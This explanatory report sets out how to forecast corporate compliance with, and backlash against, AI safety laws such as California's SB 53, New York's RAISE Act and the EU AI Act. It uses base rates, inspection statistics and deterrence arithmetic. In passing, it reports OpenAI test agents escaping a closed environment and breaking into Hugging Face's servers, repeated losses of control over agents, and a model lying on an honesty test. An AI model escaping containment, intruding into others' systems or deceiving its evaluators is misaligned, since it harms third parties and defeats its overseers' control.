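# Predicting compliance with, and backlash against, mandatory AI safety rules

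## The rules, the parties they bind and the ways of resisting them

Mandatory AI safety rules are legal duties that governments place on companies that build, host or sell artificial intelligence. They are meant to prevent serious harm, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, a large cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted such rules, and members of the US Congress had proposed three federal bills.

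Some companies will do what a mandatory AI safety law requires. Others will do the least they can defend, or arrange their business so that the law does not apply to them. A few may lie, and some will sue or lobby for repeal. Tax authorities, factory inspectors and health departments have dealt with the same mix of responses for decades, and forecasters can draw on their experience. But forecasters first need to know what a given rule requires, who must follow it, and what would count as compliance.

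### Three kinds of rule

Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about AI training runs or computing clusters above a set size. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a FLOP threshold is a legal cut-off for the number of operations used to train a model. Current laws use 10^25 or 10^26. A developer can estimate a model's total before training with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25. This is nine times the lower threshold and just under the upper one, which the model would cross with four trillion more tokens.

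The government therefore relies mainly on developers to tell it whether a rule covers them. Cloud companies and chip firms keep their own records of the hardware they rent out or sell, so legislators can require them to report too. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, created the first US compute-reporting duty. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud providers would report foreign customers training large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

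Licensing goes further, barring a developer from training or releasing a model until a regulator approves it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. The duty falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, but licensing also makes work for the state, because each model has to be tested. Commenting on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a testing requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, has the capacity to carry it out.

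A deployment ban is an order not to offer a model or service in a jurisdiction, or to withdraw it. It affects the most people. The developer has to switch the service off, cloud platforms may have to stop hosting it, and businesses that built products on the model (business deployers) have to find another. Ordinary users often have no legal duty under the ban, but they can still determine how much it achieves, because some will look for access through another country or keep a copy they have already downloaded.

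Licensing and a power to ban both let an official stop a release, but only licensing blocks the release when the official does nothing. A short-staffed regulator therefore holds up every company under licensing and lets every model through under a power to ban, and I expect the complaints to come from opposite sides.

### The law in December 2026

Most of the law now in force is milder than any of these. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The statutes use size thresholds to determine who must comply, but they mainly require documents and timely warnings.

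California's SB 53 set the pattern by requiring large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their models from theft and work with outside parties (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Each company writes its own framework and is then legally bound to follow it. New York's RAISE Act also requires registration. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its portal on 10 November 2026 and that a spokesperson declined to say how the state would enforce the rule against a company that failed to register.

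The EU AI Act comes closest to compute reporting. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model meets the 10^25 threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. Article 93 adds a power to ban, under which the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information.

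| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Penalty or check | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers at 10^26 FLOP or more; stricter duties above $500m annual revenue | Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework, send summaries of risk from internal use (normally quarterly). All: report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1m per violation, for large developers | January 2026 | Kodama and Chen |
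| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500m | Register by 1 January 2027; publish a safety framework and model transparency reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for later violations | 1 January 2027 | Chip Dispatch |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Duties similar to California's | Independent compliance audits | Start of 2027 | Chip Dispatch |
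| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers at 10^25 FLOP or more, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | Notify the Commission; evaluate and reduce risks; report serious incidents (2 to 15 days under the Code) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Kodama and Chen; text of the Act |

The penalties differ more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

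The definitions of an incident differ too. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the European code has five days to report the theft. California's category for unauthorised access to weights covers only access that leads to death or injury, so the same theft may not need to be reported there. A forecast about incident reporting therefore needs to specify which law or code it covers.

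### Washington's accord and the three bills

Federal policy in 2026 has been voluntary, at least in form. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, invited developers to work with agencies on national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. A voluntary accord followed on 29 September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

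It is harder to say how voluntary this is in practice. Hashim and colleagues say that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Mills also reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. If that is right, Anthropic faced a licence requirement in the same month that official policy excluded licensing. A forecaster should treat the auditor deadline as a request with no statutory fine attached, from an administration that has other means of pressure.

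The three bills would replace voluntary requests with legal requirements. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July version, set out in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), covers developers of models above 10^26 operations and adds duties as they grow:

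- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years also registers, publishes a safety framework and undergoes an annual independent audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to its unredacted records at any time.

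Breaches of these duties would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A report thirty days late could therefore cost $30 million, whereas California caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million.

The same version would let the Commerce Secretary temporarily ban a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

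The bill has changed enough that a forecast based on an old draft could be wrong. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to House committees on 23 July with sponsors from both parties. That version would have barred states from adding their own frontier safety duties. By November Trahan had rewritten it as a federal floor, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, is not formally attached to the new version.

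The SAFE AI Act, released as a discussion draft on 2 December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models become more capable. The bill also carries civil penalties and leaves states free to adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months.

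Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create licensing, so no advanced model could be released without approval. He announced it on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, a separate group of senators was negotiating a bill with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft, which had not been published, would have overridden state laws.

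### Five responses to a rule

Full compliance means doing what the rule requires in substance as well as in form. Token compliance means producing the visible part, such as a document or filing, without the conduct the rule was meant to bring about. It is one form of avoision, which is conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

Avoidance is lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply or applies less. For example, the developer with the 500-billion-parameter model might stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a 10^26 threshold. Evasion is breaking the rule while concealing the breach, as the developer would do if it trained to 1.2 × 10^26 operations but reported 9 × 10^25 to the regulator.

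Open opposition is public resistance through lawsuits, lobbying, campaign money or outright refusal to comply. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the trade group NetChoice objected that one federal bill's audits could expose trade secrets. NetChoice was opposing a proposal and broke no law by doing so. Opposition becomes backlash when it is organised or widespread, is provoked by the rule itself, and aims to weaken, delay or repeal the rule.

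A company can respond in several of these ways at once. Some refusals, however, do not belong on the list. Meta's decision not to sign the European code breaks no rule, because the Act allows other ways to comply. Counting it as non-compliance would make the European figure wrong.

A hypothetical case shows how widely the measures can diverge. Five developers fall under a law like California's, and all publish a safety framework on time. Two of the frameworks cover every required heading but commit their companies to almost nothing. The law encourages this because it fines companies for breaking their own promises, and vague promises are hard to break. One of the five has also had a serious incident and not reported it. All five pay a trade association that is lobbying for repeal.

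Compliance with the law is 100 per cent if measured by publication, but 60 per cent if measured by meaningful commitments. One company in five evades the law, though the regulator's files show no evasion, and opposition is unanimous. A minister could cite some of these figures to call the law a success, and a critic could cite others to call it a failure.

That is why a compliance rate, the share of those bound by a rule who do what it requires, needs a stated test. The question "Will developers comply with the RAISE Act?" is too vague for two people to agree on an answer. A question with a clear answer is "Will every company on New York's register on 1 March 2027 have a safety framework on its website that day?" This covers only publication, so the quality of the framework needs a separate question.

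### Five companies or ten million users

The number of parties a rule binds changes the forecast as much as the type of rule does. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. The senators' draft would have applied to the most advanced models. Stan relays a list of three US companies that have them: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

With five companies, a compliance rate can take only six values, from none to all. Suppose each company has a 90 per cent chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. If their decisions are correlated, because they take similar legal advice and watch one another, that chance could be as high as 90 per cent. The expected compliance rate is 90 per cent in both cases, so a forecaster who reports only that rate omits most of what a regulator wants to know, which is whether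 any company will hold out, and which one. A single holdout may be the company with the most capable model, in which case the 80 per cent compliance rate is a poor guide to the remaining danger.

If a ban binds or affects ten million users, and each independently has the same 90 per cent chance of complying, chance alone would move the overall compliance rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The greater risk to a forecast is that the 90 per cent figure is wrong, or that something changes everyone's behaviour at once, such as a free tool that makes the banned service easy to reach. Surveys, traffic data and earlier bans help in judging these risks, and no single user's opinion matters much.

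Forecasting how companies will respond is closer to predicting a negotiation. The forecaster can examine what each company has said, what it earns in the jurisdiction, what delay would cost it and what its rivals are doing. The regulator can also watch each company individually, which makes some kinds of evasion harder. But large developers can hire lobbyists, go to court or threaten to keep a product out of a market, so the rule may change before anyone has to obey it. A user who dislikes a ban has few of those options and is more likely to ignore it quietly.

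Business deployers fall in between. There are too many to study individually, and they differ too much in size and legal staff for one average to describe them. The better comparison for this group is ordinary business regulation, where inspectors apply the same rule to large and small firms and find different problems in each.

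## Setting a starting estimate from compliance with AI rules so far

Before putting a number on compliance, a forecaster has to settle which parties the rule covers, what they must do to pass, who checks, and by what date. For OpenAI and SB 53, a usable question might be whether the system card for the company's first major model of 2027 will assign a risk tier in every category of OpenAI's own framework within a week of release. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Two readers with no tie to OpenAI or its critics would judge the result. This question covers only one duty under one law at one company, but its answer can be checked, and several such questions together give a fair picture of how the law is working.

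### Why the base rate comes first

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. A forecast starts with the base rate because the same evidence leads to very different forecasts from different starting points. Suppose a company hires a head of compliance, and a forecaster thinks companies that later obey a rule are twice as likely to do this as companies that don't. If half of comparable companies obeyed comparable rules, the odds of compliance rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent. If only one in ten did, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18 per cent.

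Forecasters who don't base their starting estimate on past compliance with AI rules tend to base it on whatever is in the news. In late 2026, that would be California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is a poor guide to whether another company, such as Google, will publish a required document on time.

AI rules are new, so there is little evidence on compliance with them. Researchers have measured compliance best under a city law on hiring software, and next best for a set of promises companies made to the White House. The frontier AI laws have so far led to allegations, denials and official questions, which are harder to turn into a compliance rate.

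### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates or choose whom to promote must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for race and gender bias. It must also post the results and tell candidates about the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked what employers had posted. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the companies' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with a job open in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Eleven employers had posted both.

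PYMNTS reported in *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* that only 18 of the 391 employers had complied. The data don't show that the other 373 broke the law. It applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so two employers using identical software can have different duties.

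Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply with the law, but they cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. An employer with no visible report may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but keep it private, or have posted it where nobody can find it, or it may send its notices by email.

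The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers the law applied to, which is unknown. If 40 per cent of them used a covered tool, the law applied to about 107, and 14 reports give a compliance rate of 13 per cent. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. If those replies were typical, the law applied to about 31 of the 267, and the rate is 45 per cent. But employers had an obvious reason to give that answer, and those with something to hide were probably less likely to reply.

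One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of the law. The city might welcome that choice, but in the raw count the company looks the same as an employer that ignored its duty.

The published audits were also suspiciously good. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects people from each group by the rate for the most favoured group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result may reasonably fear a discrimination suit more than a city fine. So even if each published report is accurate, together they are a poor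 sample of the tools in use.

The starting estimate also depends on when the reports were counted. Wright and colleagues found 19 reports a month after the law took effect, five of them from software vendors not bound by the law. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. Some of that growth may come from better searching, but a forecaster who used only the 2023 count would probably start too low for a law in its second or third year.

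### Who does the counting

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases.

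By the city's count, about 97 per cent of the 32 companies complied. If each of the 17 potential problems belonged to a different company, only 15 companies complied, or 47 per cent. That figure would be higher if some companies had several problems, or if some of the potential problems were not violations. Even so, a forecast of the true rate would have needed a very different number from a forecast of the official rate.

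The department relied on complaints to find offenders, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. That may not mean employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. Most job seekers would also have had no way of knowing that a tool had screened them.

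The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints. If it does, recorded violations could rise even if employers behave no worse. Anyone forecasting from official figures should check whether the inspection method changed during the period they cover.

### What companies do when nothing compels them

In 2023 the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. They faced no fines for breaking these promises, so their record suggests how much companies might comply without a law.

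Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

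The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent. The other ten companies averaged about 41 per cent. Size alone does not explain the gap, since Apple and Nvidia were both in the lower group. A more likely explanation is that the commitments described work frontier developers were already doing.

Companies also kept some promises far more often than others. All 16 published what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Companies scored an average of 17 per cent on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero.

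A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its model weights well but see no reason to describe how. A law that requires disclosure could therefore raise such scores quickly without changing companies' underlying practices. The choice of denominator also inflated one of Wang and colleagues' averages. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they made no models that generate either. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 per cent.

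Even interpreting the promises was difficult. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76 per cent. With wording that vague, a company and its critics can disagree in good faith about whether it has kept its promises. The compliance rate also depends on the test. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, but no company met all 30, so the rate would be zero on an all-or-nothing test.

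### First disputes under SB 53

California's SB 53 makes promises of this kind binding, and the best-documented dispute so far concerns OpenAI.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as California's SB 53 requires. The contents list includes risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to placing each new model in a tier from one to three in each category. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers, and alleged at least three breaches of SB 53.

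OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

Anyone can open the system cards and see that the tiers are missing. It is less certain that this breaks the law, because OpenAI could have assessed loss of control internally without publishing the result, and a court might accept the older policy as a substitute. A forecaster should record this as one credible allegation about three releases, on which no court had ruled when the group made it.

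OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as high-risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project said the rating should have triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. According to Fortune (2026), it conceded that the wording of its policy was "ambiguous". Ambiguous wording may help a company defend itself, but it makes compliance harder for others to measure.

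Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the Midas Project's case against Google, xAI and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Google released an upgraded version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think mode in February 2026. It first said that evaluations of an earlier model covered the upgrade, then said it had done additional ones. xAI set a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, saying the rule did not apply to coding models. That was in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so a forecaster can use it as evidence of xAI's habits but cannot count it as a breach of the law.

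Anthropic's case is different because nobody accuses it of breaking the document that binds it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher says that the legal document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law gives companies a reason to promise cautiously, so the choice need not show bad faith. But if Gallagher's description is right, Anthropic can comply fully with its framework while the law adds little to its safety, which is avoision or close to it.

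California is still building the means to check what companies disclose. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. They say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For now, forecasters can count many disclosures but have very little verification of them.

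### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who argued for incident reporting had this kind of event in mind, but California said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Fortune (2026) describes the rule as generally requiring a company to report a loss of control only when it leads to injuries or damages.

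On the state's reading, a gap in the law meant that no duty applied in this episode. The episode should therefore be left out of the compliance rate rather than counted as a success or a failure.

A minister may care less about the compliance rate than about the share of all serious incidents that companies report. If ten serious incidents happen in a year, the law covers four of them, and companies report three of those four, the compliance rate is 75 per cent, but the regulator learns of only 30 per cent of the incidents through the reporting duty. Widening the legal definition of an incident could raise the share reported but lower the compliance rate, since companies would have more duties to miss. Critics could then cite the lower compliance rate as evidence that the law was failing, even though it had improved.

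California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the intrusion and related conduct. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's unfair competition law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. Both are much older than SB 53 and cover businesses of every kind. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. But the caption alone doesn't justify recording the suit as the first big enforcement action under SB 53, or resolving a question such as "Will California enforce SB 53 in 2026?" as a yes.

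The complaint does bear on compliance more broadly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this, and its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Until a court rules, the case is evidence that a state will use general laws where a specific one falls short, but it does not yet show how often developers disobey.

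### European signatures and questions

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, but Meta did not. Whether a company signed is useful mainly as a clue to how much it will cooperate, because a company can sign and then break its commitments.

The EU's AI Office began enforcement on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, by sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler says that providers of the riskiest models got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office as very cooperative before August and reads the letters as a sign that it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

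In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Forecasters can date and check requests for information and companies' replies. Whether a company answers by the deadline is a fair early test of its attitude, and is much easier to resolve than whether it has managed its risks properly. But a request does not establish a breach, and a second request may mean only that the first answer was incomplete.

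### Inference from a handful of companies

If all five frontier developers publish a required document on time, the starting estimate for compliance should still be below 100 per cent. Even if each had a 55 per cent chance of publishing on time, all five would do so about one time in twenty, because 0.55^5 is roughly 0.05. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Five out of five becomes six out of seven, or 86 per cent, and four out of five becomes five out of seven, or 71 per cent. These figures still assume that the companies decide independently.

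Silence from a regulator needs its own correction. Say there is a 30 per cent chance that a company has broken a rule, and inspectors would catch a breach 25 per cent of the time. They look and find nothing. The chance of a hidden breach is now

(0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70) = 24 per cent.

The clean result from the weak inspection barely lowers the estimate. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of breaches, the same result would lower it to about 4 per cent. Enforcement of New York's hiring law looks much more like the weak inspection, since the city recorded one problem where state auditors saw 17.

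A company may also not know about all of its own incidents. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by advocacy groups against five developers, refers to reports that companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models acted on their own. These are claims by parties to lawsuits, and the events surely differ in seriousness. But even an honest company can file an incomplete report, and a rise in reported incidents may come from better monitoring.

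Companies' own accounts of their risks also deserve some discount. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded in November 2026 that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. A report can be on time and cover the right topics but still make the risks look smaller than they are. Uuk summarises a letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups therefore want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

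Accusations can make compliance look worse than it is, because a watchdog looks for broken promises and publishes the ones it finds. The Midas Project's list covers four leading developers, but nobody has published a matching list of the commitments they kept. It would be wrong to conclude that every frontier developer breaks its framework, just as it was wrong to conclude that 95 per cent of New York employers broke the hiring law.

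### Starting ranges

The ranges below are judgements drawn from this record. They are starting points for a law in its first two years with modest enforcement.

| Who and what | Starting range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large, visible developer publishes a required document on time | 85–95% | All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues published their models' capabilities; the four developers that Gallagher criticises all have frameworks |
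| Large, visible developer keeps a given specific commitment | 65–85% | Frontier Model Forum members scored 67–83% on voluntary promises |
| One of many smaller firms posts a required document | 10–45% of those covered | Local Law 144 reports, under different guesses about how many employers the law covered |
| One of many smaller firms posts a document that also meets the rule | 5–35% of those covered | The row above, combined with the Comptroller's review |

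The top row stops short of 100 per cent partly because xAI published its full framework six months after its own deadline. The range for commitments applies to each promise separately. If a company made ten promises and had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping each, it would have only an 11 per cent chance of keeping all ten, so the starting estimate for perfect adherence should be far lower. Incident reports have no row because nobody outside the companies knows how many reportable incidents have occurred, and any range narrower than about 40 to 90 per cent would be too precise for the evidence.

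The last row's range for smaller firms is the product of two estimates. If 10 to 45 per cent of covered firms post something, and 45 to 75 per cent of what they post is sound, the combined range is about 5 to 34 per cent. The 45 per cent estimate for soundness assumes that the Comptroller's 17 problems fell on 17 different companies, and the 75 per cent estimate assumes about two problems per company.

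All the small-firm evidence comes from one city and one law, and many of the employers in the sample were large enough to recruit graduates from a leading university. Truly small firms have fewer lawyers and may comply less, so a forecaster should lean towards the bottom of the range for them. If a law requires firms to register, which gives the regulator a list of the firms covered, the top of the range is a better starting estimate.

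## Calculating whether a violation pays

The starting ranges come from companies that mostly faced weak enforcement and small fines. A forecaster can adjust a range for a particular rule by estimating what a company would gain from breaking the rule and what the breach would probably cost. Economists have done this for crime and tax evasion since the 1960s, and their models are simple enough to work through by hand.

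### Gain, detection and penalty

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than they would get by spending their time and money on something else. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this means it will violate a rule when

G > p × F

A violation pays if the detection probability, p, is below the break-even value G / F, where G is the gain from the violation and F is the penalty. Detection means that the authorities find the violation and prove it. If a company gains $10 million and the fine is $50 million, the violation pays whenever p is below 20 per cent.

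In this formula, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. People with experience of the courts tend to think that certainty matters more, which Becker showed is true only if offenders like risk. If they dislike risk, a rare, large fine deters them more than a frequent, small one with the same average cost.

Becker also pointed out that detection costs the state money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. So if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those who are caught. Regulators enforcing AI laws can't do this, because legislators have capped the fines.

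### Hiding part of the truth

Companies can break many reporting duties partly or completely. A developer with ten incidents can report all ten, or eight, or none. Allingham and Sandmo modelled this kind of choice for income tax in 1972. Sandmo's later review, *An Evasive Topic*, describes their taxpayer as someone who dislikes risk and chooses under uncertainty.

The taxpayer earns W and declares X. The tax rate is t. If the authority finds undeclared income, it charges a penalty rate s on that income instead of t, and s is higher than t. The detection probability is p, as before, and U(…) is the value the taxpayer puts on having a given amount of money left. The taxpayer picks the X that maximises

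(1 − p) × U(W − tX) + p × U(W − tX − s(W − X))

The first term covers the case where the authority doesn't discover the hidden amount, W − X. The second covers the case where it does, and the taxpayer pays s on that amount.

To see whether any evasion pays, start with an honest taxpayer who considers hiding one dollar. That saves t in tax and costs s with probability p, so the expected gain is t − ps. Hiding something therefore pays when

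p × s < t

Risk aversion doesn't change this condition, because the two outcomes are almost the same when only one dollar is at stake. But it limits how much the taxpayer hides, since the possible loss grows with the hidden amount.

With a tax rate of 30 per cent and a penalty rate of 60 per cent, every taxpayer who faces less than a 50 per cent chance of detection should hide some income. Tax authorities audit far fewer than half of all taxpayers, yet many people declare all their income. *An Evasive Topic* considers other assumptions about taxpayers' preferences that might explain why some people never evade, but evidence from audits suggests a simpler reason for much of their honesty.

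The same condition applies to incident reports if t is the company's cost of reporting one more incident and s is the fine for omitting it. If a report would cost the company $5 million in bad publicity and the maximum fine is $1 million, the company would save money by omitting the incident even if it were certain to be caught.

### Releasing a month early

Suppose a developer can release a model a month early by skipping safety tests it promised in its published framework. The extra month is worth $100 million, and the developer's annual turnover is $30 billion. A real forecast would replace these assumed figures with estimates for the company concerned.

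California's cap of $1 million per violation cannot deter this company by itself. Even if detection were certain, the company would keep $99 million after paying the fine. The maximum European fine, 3 per cent of turnover, is $900 million, which deters once the probability of detection, p, exceeds 100 / 900, or about 11 per cent.

That 11 per cent is probably too low. The European Commission may fine a company much less than the maximum, and with a $90 million fine, one-tenth of the maximum, the violation would be profitable even if detection were certain. Fines also arrive late, which reduces their present cost. If the company discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a $900 million fine in five years costs it about $559 million today, and the break-even probability rises to 18 per cent.

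Under the daily penalties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, breaching an ordinary duty for a month would cost at most $30 million, which is still well below the gain. Defying a temporary ban for a month would cost up to $300 million, so the break-even probability is one-third. Open defiance would probably lose money, because anyone can see whether a banned model is still on sale and detection would be close to certain.

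A fine is only one possible cost of a violation. Customers may leave, injured parties may sue, and a regulator may order the model off the market. Each loss has its own probability, because customers can leave over an allegation that no regulator proves. The table adds assumed values for these losses.

| Possible loss | Assumed size | Assumed chance | Expected cost, California-style law | Expected cost, EU-style law |
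|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1m or $900m | 10% | $0.1m | $90m |
| Lost customers | $200m | 30% | $60m | $60m |
| Lawsuits | $500m | 5% | $25m | $25m |
| Order to withdraw the model | $600m | 5% | None | $30m |
| Total | | | $85.1m | $205m |

The violation still pays under the California-style law, by about $15 million, but not under the EU-style law, even though the expected fine alone is $10 million less than the gain. If the chance of losing customers were 40 per cent rather than 30, the California total would rise to about $105 million and the violation would no longer pay there either. The California forecast therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody has measured, so the forecaster should try several values.

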